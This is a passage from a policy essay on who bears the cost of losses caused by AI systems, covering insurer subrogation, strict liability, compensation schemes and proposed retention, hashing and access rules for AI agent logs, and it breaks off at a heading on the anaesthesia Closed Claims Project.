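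*a* × (*p* × *R* − *C*).

Suppose workshops like Ruth Hale's each have a 1% chance a year of a $40,000 flood. Lakeside Mutual needs $400 a year from each to pay claims, before running costs. If Lakeside always had the agent's logs, and so gained an average of $9,000 by pursuing each claim, it could charge $310 instead.

Hale might never have brought such a case herself, because she would have been risking $15,000 of her own money. Lakeside can spread that risk over many claims and has already investigated the loss. The extra lawsuits deter careless behaviour but add to society's legal costs, and Polinsky and Shavell leave open which effect is larger.

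Partial cover makes recovery less attractive to the insurer. Under the *made-whole rule*, a default rule in American law, a policyholder whose insurance did not cover the full loss is paid before the insurer from the proceeds of a successful suit. If Hale had lost $60,000, Lakeside had paid $40,000 and Tern owed only $30,000, Hale would get the first $20,000 and Lakeside the remaining $10,000. Lakeside would not sue if it expected the suit to cost $15,000. Polinsky and Shavell think that policyholders with partial cover should often receive some of the proceeds, though not necessarily enough to cover their full loss. This would not encourage policyholders to be careless, because a suit succeeds only if a court finds that somebody else caused the accident.

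### How much of the cost reaches the developer

Developers pay through recovery only if several steps succeed in sequence. The table follows $10 million of losses caused by AI systems through these steps. All its percentages are invented, since nobody appears to have published real ones.

| Step | Assumed share | What remains of $10 million | Can logs raise the share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance covers the loss | 60% | $6,000,000 | No |
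| The insurer recognises that AI caused it | 50% | $3,000,000 | Yes |
| The insurer pursues the developer | 40% | $1,200,000 | Yes, by making a case cheaper and more likely to succeed |
| The claim succeeds | 60% | $720,000 | Yes, if the developer was at fault |
| The insurer can recover the full sum | 80% | $576,000 | Rarely, since this depends mostly on contracts and shared blame |

The developer pays about 6% of the losses. No single step looks disastrous, but the shares multiply.

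Now suppose better logs raise recognition to 80%, pursuit to 60% and success to 70%. The developer would then pay about 16%. Even if insurers recognised every AI loss, pursued every developer and won every time, its share could not exceed 48%, because logs do nothing for people without insurance and little about contractual caps. The improvement might also be smaller than it looks, because insurers pursue their best cases first. The extra claims would tend to be weaker, so the success rate might fall.

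Motor insurance provides a rough check on the table's figures. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study in which motor insurers recovered 27% of what they had paid for collisions. In the table, insurers recover just under 10% of what they pay, and the better logs would raise that to 27%. A 27% recovery rate seems ambitious for AI claims, since claims against other drivers are usually much simpler.

A developer paying 6% of the losses has little reason to prevent them. Spending on safety would save it money only if each dollar prevented more than $17 of harm. With the better logs, the threshold would be about $6. These figures understate the incentive, because a developer also has to pay its own lawyers and may lose customers after a bad accident. Under a fault-based law, the right target is less than 100% of losses. If half the losses involved no defect or carelessness, a perfectly accurate system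 would charge developers for only the other half.

### Paying twice for one injury

One way to raise the developer's share is *strict liability*, which makes the developer pay for harm its system causes even if nobody can prove a defect or carelessness. Many legal scholars favour this for AI because the systems are hard to inspect. Mark Geistfeld, the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make the people it is meant to protect worse off.

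The objection is based on the overlap between victims' own insurance and companies' liability insurance. Under strict liability, the developer would buy more liability insurance and pass the cost on in its prices, so customers would pay for both kinds. They would lose overall if the added liability insurance cost them more than they gained from safer products.

The extra cost can be large because insurance is expensive to run. *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* (Franzoni, 2026) puts administrative costs at 30% to 40% of premiums in most markets. Suppose a household robot injures its owner, whose health insurer pays a $10,000 hospital bill. If 35% of premiums go on administration, the robot's maker has to pay about $15,400 in liability premiums to fund a second $10,000 payment.

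Subrogation removes the double payment, but the claim is still administered twice. If the health insurer spends $1,500 to recover the $10,000, it can lower its customers' premiums by $8,500. Those customers, assuming they also buy the robots, have paid $15,400 through higher prices and saved $8,500. They are $6,900 worse off, and the hospital bill has moved from one insurer to another. Strict liability would be worth this cost only if, for every such bill, it led the maker to prevent more than $6,900 of further harm, after subtracting the cost of the precautions.

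Geistfeld's abstract does not mention subrogation. An answer based on subrogation would leave out compensation for pain and suffering. Courts generally bar insurers from collecting that part of an award, because the policy never covered it. Rosenberg and Adediran, in *Strengthening the Power of Health Care Insurers to Regulate Medical Device Risks*, cite an older estimate that this compensation makes up about half of what injured people win in American courts. Customers pay for these awards in the price of the product, although hardly anyone chooses to buy insurance against pain.

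Franzoni's model partly supports Geistfeld. In the model, when both sides can buy insurance, damages should be below the full loss if victims can insure more cheaply than developers, which Franzoni considers plausible. But damages should rise with the cost of the victim's insurance, so the case for charging the developer is stronger when victims can get only expensive cover.

High insurance costs also make prevention more valuable. In one of Franzoni's examples, a person earning $70,000 a year has a 1% chance of losing $50,000. A precaution that removed the risk would save $500 on average. But the person dislikes risk and can insure only by paying 30% on top of the expected loss, so the precaution is worth $577. A court that counted only the $500 would wrongly excuse a developer for refusing to spend $550 on the precaution. Any comparison of safety benefits with insurance costs should therefore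 include the insurance people no longer need when accidents are rarer.

Geistfeld's objection is most persuasive when the injuries are ordinary, the victims have good health insurance, and the developer buys separate insurance for every small claim. A very large developer might pay those claims itself, which would avoid a second insurer's overheads but not administrative and legal costs. The objection is much weaker for victims without insurance, because they have no existing cover to duplicate.

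### The cheaper robot

Insurance can also remove a customer's reason to choose a safer product. Logue and Hanson observed in *The First-Party Insurance Externality* (1990) that insurers rarely adjust premiums to reflect which products customers buy or how carefully they use them.

Suppose there are two household robots. Over its lifetime, the first causes an average of $120 in medical bills and the second only $20.

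| | Less safe robot | Safer robot |
|---|---|---|
| Shop price if the makers pay none of the medical bills | $1,000 | $1,060 |
| Price if the makers pay 10% | $1,012 | $1,062 |
| Price if the makers pay 60% | $1,072 | $1,072 |
| Price if the makers pay everything | $1,120 | $1,080 |

The safer robot costs society $40 less, but a buyer whose health insurer pays the medical bills will choose the other one because its shop price is lower. This hardly changes if insurers recover money from the makers at roughly the rate in the earlier calculation. The safer robot would be cheaper in the shop only if the makers paid more than 60% of the medical bills.

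In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue applies this reasoning to AI and argues that companies should pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI systems when three conditions hold. First, the company must be the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply and that will respond to having to pay. Second, consumers must have little reason to avoid the risk themselves, because of the insurance problem and because people misjudge risks. Third, the remaining accidents must be largely independent of one another, so that the company can insure against them and include the cost in its price.

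The third condition fails for financial and legal AI. A stock market crash can make all of an AI adviser's customers lose money at once, and the adviser could not have prevented the crash. Logue would instead rely on duties of care and loyalty, with strict liability for failures of execution. An AI broker would have to pay if it bought the wrong shares, but not if a sensible purchase fell in value.

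The claim that insurers ignore product choices applies much more to health insurance than to business insurance. Lakeside can ask Harrow Cycles, the shop whose agent issued 400 wrong refunds, which agent it uses, and charge a higher premium if the agent is bad. Health insurers also have some influence over medical AI. Rosenberg and Adediran point out that these insurers decide which medical devices to pay for and see the bills when devices injure patients.

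Bystanders are a harder problem for any scheme that relies on the victim's own insurer. Hale did not choose the heating agent and could not have switched it off, so Lakeside could double her premium without making the agent any safer. Only recovery from Northgate or Tern would put financial pressure on a company that could have prevented the flood.

Rosenberg and Adediran raise the opposite concern, that recovery can make insurers less watchful. A health insurer that expects to get its money back has less reason to refuse a dangerous device. This is a real problem where recovery is common, but an insurer that expects to recover 10% of its payments still bears the other 90%. If recovery worked well enough to weaken the insurer's incentive much, developers would already be paying a much larger share.

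### Charging developers without proving fault

Fault-based lawsuits over modest losses often cost more to bring than they could recover, so developers may in practice be immune from them. If proving a defect costs $15,000, an insurer will never pursue a single $10,000 loss, even if it is certain to win. If the insurer had to prove only that the AI system caused the loss, and could do so for $3,000, the claim would be worth bringing whenever the chance of success exceeded 30%. Grouping matching claims can make fault-based suits affordable, as in the *Blackbaud* case, but this isn't possible for an isolated mistake.

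Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, gives a qualified defence of fault-based negligence law for *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. One reason is that negligence law can take account of benefits that the developer is not paid for. A model that answers medical questions might help a million people for free and harm a hundred. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm without crediting it for the benefits, which might lead it to withdraw a useful service. This is a good argument against applying strict liability to every kind of AI harm, but the insurer with a $10,000 loss may still have no affordable remedy under negligence law.

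Logue would replace such lawsuits with a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation, the American system that pays employees injured at work regardless of who was to blame. A person hurt by a delivery robot would apply to a government body and receive an amount set by a fixed schedule, including compensation for non-financial losses. In exchange, victims would lose the right to sue under state law for the injuries the statute covered.

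This would greatly reduce the evidence a victim needed, but it would not end disputes over causation. It is easy to see that a robot ran over someone's foot, but if an AI system misreads a scan and a patient with advanced cancer dies, somebody has to decide whether a correct reading would have saved the patient. People with unusually strong claims could also receive less money. Most of the verdict in the Florida Autopilot case was punitive damages, which a schedule of fixed benefits would not provide.

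Another approach would still have the victim's insurer pay but remove the lawsuit against the developer. According to Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed that the US government collect fees from makers of self-driving cars and use them to reimburse motor insurers. The fees would eventually depend on how often each company's cars crashed.

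If the fees repaid insurers in full for every loss they recognised as AI-caused, the last three steps of the earlier calculation would disappear, and developers would pay 60% × 50% = 30% of all losses instead of 6%. Logs that raised the recognition rate from 50% to 80% would increase the developers' share to 48%. The insurer would need to know only that a particular AI system was acting and that it caused the loss, which ordinary logs can often establish.

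The drawback is that developers would also pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented, such as a burst pipe after a manager told a heating agent to turn everything off. They would presumably raise prices to cover this. The fees would also be harder to set for general AI agents than for cars. A regulator can compare cars by crashes per million miles, but no obvious equivalent exists for an agent that answers emails in one business and controls the heating in another. A developer with only five reported accidents might be careful, or its customers might have failed to notice other accidents.

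Rosenberg and Adediran would go further for medical devices by having manufacturers pay damages to the US Treasury instead of to patients or their insurers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, would first confirm that a device had caused the injury. The Justice Department could then sue or auction the claim to private lawyers. Manufacturers would pay the full cost of the injury, including pain and death. Because insurers could no longer recover anything from manufacturers, they would still have a reason to avoid dangerous devices.

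They justify bypassing patients partly on the grounds that lawsuits are an expensive form of insurance, with at least a dollar of overhead for every dollar recovered. But their plan depends on patients having other insurance and on a regulator that already investigates accidents, and no equivalent of the FDA checks what an AI booking agent did. A patient who had paid a hospital bill out of savings would also find it hard to accept that the Treasury should receive the damages.

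### Whether insurers will provide the cover

All the designs that rely on private insurance assume that insurers will sell it. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Catherine Sharkey (2026) think the worries about this are exaggerated or unwarranted. They reason that businesses already have silent cover for AI liability, and that AI-specific policies will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

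They also recommend considering each type of harm separately, because trouble insuring one kind of AI liability need not affect coverage for bodily injury or property damage. This is particularly relevant to schemes in which the victim's own insurer pays. A health policy pays for a broken leg whether or not a robot caused the fall, so the insurer doesn't have to predict how AI will behave before selling the policy. Insurance for a business's purely financial mistakes is more vulnerable to these difficulties because the insurer has to price the risk of the AI agent itself.

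Recent events give less reason to rely on existing policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS describes insurers as regulating AI "by withdrawal". The figure may overstate how much cover has disappeared, because an approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain one.

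Insurance cover for AI losses is also uneven. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used insurers' public documents to compare 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It found that some losses had explicit cover, some had only silent cover, and insurers were excluding others.

Both accounts could be right at different times. Insurers may exclude AI from general policies and then sell AI cover separately, much as they have done with cyber risks. A large company would probably buy the new policy, but a small shop might not know it needed one until after an accident, and its customers would then have no insurer to pay them first.

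Abraham and Sharkey add in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that the availability of insurance will help determine how much AI liability it is reasonable to impose. Courts should apply this idea carefully, because if judges imposed less liability when no insurance existed, companies would have less reason to buy any, and the market that Abraham and Sharkey expect might take longer to develop.

### People and losses outside the policies

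The first step of the 6% calculation removes the 40% of losses that no insurance covers. Some of these losses fall on people who have no policy. Others are of a kind that policies seldom cover, such as the distress of someone whom a chatbot falsely accused of a crime, or a job applicant's lost chance of work.

Uninsured victims can still sue the developer, but the cost will often stop them. A developer could therefore pay less for harming uninsured people than for harming insured ones, because no insurer with lawyers and thousands of similar claims would sue it. Better logs could increase this difference if insurers could obtain them but individuals could not.

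Buying less than full cover can be sensible. In Franzoni's example, a person who could lose $50,000 would do best to insure only about $9,000 of it, because the insurance costs 30% more than the expected loss. A law based on the assumption that sensible people are fully insured would leave that person to bear the rest of the loss.

Public programmes fill some of the gap. Medicare and Medicaid, the US health programmes for older people and people on low incomes, can also recover what they paid from whoever caused an injury. When they do not, taxpayers bear the cost. The Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?* makes this complaint about ordinary car crashes, where health and disability insurers or the public, instead of carmakers, bear much of the cost.

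A manufacturer-funded scheme can pay everyone who suffers a covered injury, whether or not they have insurance. Covington describes one proposal, modelled on the US vaccine injury programme, in which the US road safety regulator would process claims involving self-driving cars and pay them from such a fund. Logue's statute would cover the same people.

Fixed schedules might also be fairer. Rosenberg and Adediran point out that all buyers of a product pay the same amount towards liability costs through its price, but wealthier victims tend to win larger awards. A part-time cleaner and a surgeon who buy the same robot pay equally for the maker's insurance, but if the robot injures them both, the surgeon will probably recover far more in lost earnings.

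None of these physical-injury schemes would compensate the rejected job applicant. A legislature could add fixed payments for discrimination or false accusations, but a fund would then have to decide whether the AI's decision was wrong as well as whether it caused the harm. That would bring back much of the inquiry that no-fault compensation is meant to avoid.

### Accidents too large for insurers

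The developer may be unable to repay an insurer that pays after a catastrophe. Suppose an AI system causes $500 billion of damage and its developer has $50 billion in assets. Even if insurers paid every victim and proved the developer at fault, they would recover only 10% of what they paid. Many would probably fail before recovering it, because all the claims would arrive at once.

The developer's limited assets also weaken its reason to prevent the accident. If the chance of the accident is one in 1,000 a year, the expected damage is $500 million a year, and society should be willing to spend $400 million a year on a precaution that eliminates the risk. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year, and it would not pay for the precaution unless something else made it do so.

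*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), which Trout's employer did not fund, examines whether insurance can correct problems like this. Insurance normally encourages some carelessness because someone else will pay for the accident. It reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to offset this, for example by charging riskier customers more, inspecting them, requiring precautions or refusing to cover them. Some insurers have enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced policies to win customers or helped customers hide information.

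Trout finds the least room for improvement in small risks and in accidents involving a company's own products, because customers already punish bad products. A booking agent that keeps choosing the wrong dates will lose business whether or not anyone sues. There is most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt people outside the market, where customers apply little pressure and companies tend to underestimate the danger. Trout thinks leading AI developers are especially likely to underestimate it because they are racing for market share and many have overconfident founders.

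Insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophes for which Trout thinks insurance has the most potential, so a government would have to intervene. Trout recommends requiring developers to buy cover limited to catastrophic risks, preferably from a single specialised *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Because the members would pay for one another's disasters, each should want the others inspected. Developers could not meet the requirement through a *pure captive*, an insurer that a company sets up to insure only itself, because the risk would stay with the company.

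Unlike the victim's insurer, the mutual would insure the developers, so it could demand their test results and incident reports before agreeing to cover them. Lakeside has to ask for such records after a flood, from a company with good reason to refuse. Trout also finds that insurance works best as a form of regulation when the law makes one party responsible, either without proof of fault or to the exclusion of everyone else. The mutual would then have less need to argue over who in the supply chain had caused the accident.

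The premium would be difficult to set because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base it on. The cover would also be too small to motivate the precaution. Adding $100 billion of insurance to the developer's $50 billion would bring the combined expected loss to $150 million a year, well below the precaution's $400 million cost. The mutual might insist on cheaper measures, but a regulator would have to require this precaution.

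Someone would still have to pay victims the remaining $350 billion, and only a government plausibly could. Promising that money in advance creates what Trout calls *charity hazard*, in which a company that expects a public rescue has less reason to avoid needing one. A government could reduce the hazard by charging developers an annual fee for the guarantee, set higher for those with weak safeguards, but it would then need access to their safety records long before anyone had a claim.

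## The retention, logging and access rules that the cases point to

The table compares what an insurer would find in each case so far. No insurer paid first in the Tesla or ChatGPT lawsuits, so those rows show what an insurer with a similar claim would face.

| Case | Who pays first | What recovery requires | Main record and its holder | Retention | Who may see it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
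| South Korea, self-driving cars | Owner's motor insurer | Proof that a defect caused the crash | Recorder data, held by the owner | Six months | The public committee; the insurer, through its customer | Fine of up to 20 million won |
| Great Britain, self-driving cars | The car's insurer | Proof that the manufacturer or someone else was liable to the victim | Recorder data, often held by the company responsible for the car | 39 months under consideration | No general right yet | Unsettled |
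| Florida Autopilot crash | No scheme | Proof of a defect or negligence | Crash snapshot, held by Tesla | No general minimum | Parties to a lawsuit | Court can impose costs or other sanctions |
| ChatGPT copyright suit | No scheme | Proof of fault | Conversations, held by OpenAI | 30 days for ordinary API logs, none under zero retention | Parties to a lawsuit | Court can impose sanctions, but not for lawful early deletion |
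| Blackbaud | Customers' cyber insurers | Proof that a broken contract caused the costs | Security records, held by Blackbaud | No general minimum | Parties to a lawsuit | Claim may fail before discovery |
| European Union | Victim's own insurer, if any | Proof of defect and causation, with some presumptions | Logs, held by developer or deployer | At least six months for high-risk systems | A claimant that has sued, by court order | Court presumes a defect if the company disobeyed an order, but probably not if it deleted the log lawfully |
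| Business AI agents | The business's own insurer | Proof of which company was at fault | Actions, instructions and versions, split among several companies | Set by contract | Set by contract | Insurer may have nobody to pursue |

Each set of rules lacks something an insurer needs. In Britain, the main gap is access to data. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at the motor research centre Thatcham Research, told Insurance Times in 2026 that because of this gap "it's not going to work" as things stand.

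### A minimum rule

A legislature could combine the best parts of these schemes in a rule for businesses whose AI systems act with little supervision. The periods in days below are suggestions.

1. The system records every action that affects something outside it, such as a payment, a message to a customer or a command to a machine. It also records human approvals, changes of version, detected accidents and near misses.
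2. The business keeps a small core record of each action. It keeps the full text of every session for 90 days, and for longer if someone reports serious harm.
3. It keeps the core record for the limitation period for injury claims, plus three months.
4. Notice of a claim puts a *hold* on the relevant records, which means that nobody may delete them. Any company that receives the notice must pass it on to its suppliers.
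5. Each company supplies the core record within two working days and, in serious cases, the rest within 30 days.
6. The injured person gets the same records as the insurer.
7. If a company cannot produce a record it had to keep, the court presumes against that company whatever the record would have settled.

### What to record

The rule is based on actions because a faulty system often fails to detect its own mistakes. One Korean test car never registered that another car had hit it, and Harrow's agent had no basis for flagging refunds it had classified as correct. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, also recommends choosing which events to preserve based on their consequences. High-impact events would include commands to outside systems, changes to access rights, human approvals and data transfers.

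Near misses are harder to define. In its 2024 data-sharing principles, the Association of British Insurers (ABI) argues that collecting data only when an airbag goes off would miss many collisions. It wants data whenever a self-driving car moves or brakes unusually, even without an impact. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of sudden braking. A broad definition would produce so many harmless reports that the useful ones would be hard to find, and a vague one would let companies record almost nothing. A narrow test that would be easier to check is whether a person or a safeguard blocked or reversed something the agent tried to do.

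The core record would show what the agent did and when, on whose instructions, with which software and with what result. The recorder built in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also stores which safeguards checked an action and which other agent, if any, requested it. It leaves out the model's reasoning because the reasoning varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and the developer's contract may forbid customers to log it. That is sensible for routine records, but investigators may need the reasoning after serious harm, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in, so the fuller record should include it where it exists.

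The weakness of keeping two levels of record is that nobody knows at first which claims will become serious. One wrong $150 refund hardly justifies a full record, but 400 of them do. Ninety days should be long enough for many such patterns to appear, but some faults will take longer. For those, the core records would show which other customers had used the same version, but not what the agent had read before it acted.

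### How long to keep it

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered requiring victims to notify the police or an insurer within a set period, such as six months, so that companies could save the relevant data. This would have been cheaper than keeping everyone's data for 39 months. Lawyers and claimant groups widely opposed it because people may have good reasons for reporting late. A deadline would be less harsh in an insurer-pays-first scheme, since people who want quick payment have a reason to report early, but it would still penalise anyone who didn't know that an AI system was involved.

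The main argument against a long retention period is that it means keeping records about millions of people who never have an accident. The Commissions still chose a long period because a government can shorten it later but cannot recover deleted data. The ABI would keep the data slightly longer, for 40 months.

The hold matters because an insurer may still be pursuing the developer long after the ordinary period ends. Under the Law Commissions' recommendation, a request made within 39 months would protect the data until the insurer received it. An insurer that has received only the core record needs the hold on everything else to continue until its recovery claim is over. The duty to pass on the notice would also have helped Lakeside Mutual after the flood in Ruth Hale's workshop, because Lakeside knew who managed the building but might have needed weeks to find out whose model the heating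 agent used.

But if a notice costs nothing, insurers may send one with every claim. Companies could then delete little, and their customers would be as unhappy as OpenAI's were in 2025. Each notice should therefore name an account or place and a short period, and lapse after a year unless the insurer explains why it still needs the data.

### Who gets it, and how soon

The ABI wants data on the day of the request or the next day, in a form that claims staff can read without an expert. That seems achievable for a record of whether a car was driving itself. It is harder when three companies each hold part of an agent's log, and a small business may have nobody who knows how to retrieve its part. A rushed search could also miss the data, though Tesla had far longer than two days and still gave the wrong answer. A company that finds nothing should have to say where it looked, so the insurer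 can spot a gap in the search.

Giving the victim the same access creates a risk of fraud, because a dishonest claimant could fit a story to the log. The insurer could reduce this risk by asking the victim for a short written account first, then releasing the record without delay. An uninsured victim should be able to request the record directly from the deployer.

Access should not depend on the consent of whoever was using the AI system. The ABI points out that a car's user may be dead, badly injured, uninsured or in dispute with the insurer. Northgate, the manager of Hale's building, would also have had reason to refuse consent if its instructions had caused the flood.

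### When the record is missing

Britain has not yet decided who bears the burden of proof when data are incomplete, absent or withheld, according to Keoghs' *Autonomous Vehicles Policy*. A fine like South Korea's is simple, but a company facing a large injury claim might rather pay it than hand over a damaging log. The EU's presumption gives companies a stronger reason to cooperate. It does not currently cover lawful deletions, but a long retention period would rule out most of them.

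The presumption should cover only what the missing record would have shown. If Tern lost the log of its agent's commands, the court would presume that the agent had turned off the heating, but not that the agent was badly designed. Tern could rebut the presumption, perhaps with data from the thermostat. If Northgate lost the log instead, the presumption would apply only to Northgate.

Even this limited version could be unfair to a small business that lost its records in a cyberattack. A court could excuse a company that had kept a secure backup and lost that too. Excusing every accidental loss would go too far, because outsiders can rarely tell an accident from a deliberate deletion. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments adjust liability and discovery rules so that companies do not gain by hiding or destroying incident data.

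### Making changes visible

Once losing a log becomes costly, a company may be tempted to alter it instead. *Cryptographic hashes*, short codes that a computer calculates from files, make alterations easier to detect. Changing a single character in a file produces a different code, and in practice nobody can find another file with the same code.

In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 41 records that Tern's agent turned off the heating at 11:40 p.m., and someone at Tern later changes it to show that the agent did nothing. The new hash of entry 41 won't match the one stored in entry 42. To hide the change, Tern would have to rewrite entry 42 and every entry after it.

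Tern could do that if it held the only copy, so it has to lodge the latest hash with an outside party at regular intervals. Anyone can then compare the log with the lodged hash, and the hash doesn't reveal the log's contents.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers on a simulated log of 10,000 events, tampering with it at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Combining the hashes of every 100 entries into a single hash closed this gap. Only outside lodging detected a second, internally consistent version of the history.

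Bindschaedler and colleagues posted the hashes on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. They estimate that posting 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, or roughly a quarter of a cent per batch. A busy company could save money by posting one hash a minute for its whole service, which would cost about $1,200 a year at that price. They think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary, and that a time-stamping service may otherwise be cheaper and simpler. A law could name such a service, which would remove most of the need for a blockchain.

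None of this makes a log true or complete. The Korean car that wrongly recorded a driver turning the steering wheel would have produced a valid hash of that false entry. The method also cannot reveal an action that the recorder did not capture, or guarantee entries made after an attacker has taken over the computer. The recorder should therefore run where the agent cannot reach it. Brömme adds that a lodged hash shows only that a record existed by a certain time, not exactly when the event happened.

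If a log disappears, nobody can reconstruct its contents from the hash. But the hash would show that the company once had the log, which would help an insurer ask a court to apply the presumption about missing records.

The law does not yet require this method for AI agents. Draft UN rules for self-driving cars call for recorder data to be protected against manipulation, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The EU AI Act's logging rules don't prescribe cryptographic protection, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note.

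### Who should keep the records

The developer usually has the best technical staff and can keep records in one format for thousands of customers. But the insurer may want to sue the developer. The developer also may not know what happened after its model sent a command, and under a zero-retention contract it keeps no record of the command.

The deployer knows what the agent did to its customers, its accounts or its building. If the deployer's own insurer has paid the claim, the policy can require the deployer to hand over the log. But the deployer may want to hide a careless instruction, and a small business may lose its records when it changes software or closes.

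An independent body that held the records would have less reason to favour either side, could give insurers and victims equal access, and would still have the records if a start-up failed. The Law Commissions hoped that insurers and carmakers might agree to use a neutral server for vehicle data. But a similar server for AI agents could hold private conversations and business secrets from thousands of companies, which would make it a very attractive target for hackers.

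The best arrangement is probably to split the records. The deployer would keep the log, or pay its software supplier to do so, which would let developers go on offering zero retention. The developer would keep its version history and test results. The independent body would normally hold only hashes, and would receive a copy of the full record after serious harm. Separate copies also protect against loss. The ABI wants car data in the cloud as well as in the vehicle because a bad crash can destroy the onboard copy.

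### What storage costs

A large service that handles one million sessions a day, each producing 50 kilobytes of text (roughly 8,000 words), would generate 50 gigabytes a day. Over 39 months, that comes to about 59 terabytes.

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing all of it would cost about $14,000 a year, less than the $15,000 Lakeside expected to spend investigating one flood. Three copies would cost about $43,000 a year. Some agents produce much longer logs because they read many documents or work for hours. At 5 megabytes a session, a single copy would cost $1.4 million a year, but storing each session for the full 39 months would still cost less than half a cent.

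Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because the 59 terabytes would contain nearly 1.2 billion sessions. If there were a 1% chance each year that all of them leaked, the expected harm would exceed the $14,000 storage bill as long as the average exposed session cost its user more than about a tenth of a cent. Leaking many of these sessions would do no harm, but a leaked medical question or business plan could cost someone thousands of dollars.

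The two levels of record would greatly reduce this risk, because the service would hold the full text of 90 million sessions at a time instead of 1.2 billion. If each session involved ten actions, and each action needed the 512 bytes that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, the core records would take up about 6 terabytes and the full text another 4.5. The core records would still contain personal information, but far less than the full text does.

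Sensor data take up much more space than text. If a car's cameras and other sensors produce 100 megabytes a second and the car drives for an hour a day, keeping everything for 39 months would take about 427 terabytes for that one car, seven times the storage for the entire text service. The Department for Transport also lists energy use and carbon emissions among the drawbacks of long retention.

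A car therefore has to discard most of its sensor data and save only the moments around a trigger. The ABI asks for at least 30 seconds before an accident and 15 seconds after it, which would take 4.5 gigabytes at the same rate. Under the draft UN proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the car would save only 14 seconds of images. A car can store clips this short, but it has to recognise the event in time to save them. A text service can keep everything for 90 days and decide later what was important.

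### Privacy and trade secrets

UK data protection law allows a company to share personal data only on one of six legal grounds. The Law Commissions thought carmakers could probably rely on the insurer's legitimate interests, but would then have to weigh those interests against the user's. A statutory duty to share would remove the need for this weighing, but European and British law would still require companies to limit personal data to what they need and keep it no longer than necessary. The rule should therefore list the fields in the core record and forbid their use for advertising or training models.

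Encryption can limit what an insurer sees. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, each event has its own key, so a company can reveal three events out of a thousand and keep the rest unreadable. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, perhaps through a court order, can read every event in it.

Nobody can delete hashes from a public blockchain when a user asks for their data to be erased. The company can make the underlying record unreadable by destroying the keys, but Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether this satisfies European law depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining information could still identify someone. This is another reason to prefer an ordinary time-stamping service.

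The core record should contain few trade secrets, since it mostly describes what the system did to other people. Test results and internal instructions are more sensitive. Manufacturers told the Law Commissions that they feared insurers would search claims data for evidence to use in product liability suits. Insurers in an insurer-pays-first scheme need to do this to recover their money, so the law should expressly allow it. The law could forbid other uses of the data, such as setting premiums or helping a rival developer.

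For the most sensitive material, an independent expert could inspect the developer's files and report only the answers to agreed questions. The expert would need to search the files directly, which METR's investigators could not do at OpenAI.

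## Whether records kept for claims improve oversight

An insurer-pays-first scheme might do more than compensate victims. If insurers gather records of AI accidents to recover their money, engineers and regulators could use the same records to prevent the next accident. This argument has three premises:

1. The right to recover leads companies to keep better records.
2. Those records reach people who can act on them.
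3. Those people then make the systems safer.

All three have to be true. The strongest support comes from anaesthesia, where doctors used insurers' files to find out why patients were dying.

### What anaesthetists learned from claims

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists were 3% of the doctors with American malpractice insurance but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries. In 1984 the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the University of Washington set up the Closed Claims Project to learn from finished claims. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999), written by the project's director, explains that serious anaesthetic injuries were too rare to study easily, even with several hospitals' records combined. Insurers had already collected cases from many hospitals. A typical file held the hospital and anaesthetic records, statements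 from staff, expert reviews and the cost of the settlement.

Volunteer anaesthetists visited the insurers and filled in a standard form for each claim. They left out the names of patients, doctors, hospitals and insurers, so nobody could trace an entry back to its file. By 1999 the database held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations.

The first 900 claims included 14 cases of sudden cardiac arrest under spinal anaesthesia in young, healthy patients, a pattern that a single hospital would probably have missed. Six patients died and the other eight had permanent brain damage, although staff had managed every arrest appropriately. The researchers suspected that chest compressions were not getting enough blood to the brain while the anaesthetic was acting, and recommended giving adrenaline earlier. Later reports supported early drug treatment.

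Breathing problems were a much larger group, accounting for 522 of the 1,541 claims in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990), and 85% of those cases ended in death or brain damage. Reviewers thought better monitoring could have prevented 72% of the outcomes. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* identifies the most useful monitors as the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. Reviewers judged that using both might have prevented 93% of the preventable accidents. The preventable accidents cost 11 times as much to settle as the others, so insurers had their own reason to want the monitors.

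The society later required pulse oximetry during surgery and in the recovery room, and carbon dioxide measurement to confirm that a breathing tube was in the right place. Cheney says the project's data were the only substantial national evidence at the time, but doesn't claim that the standards depended on the project.

### How much credit the project deserves

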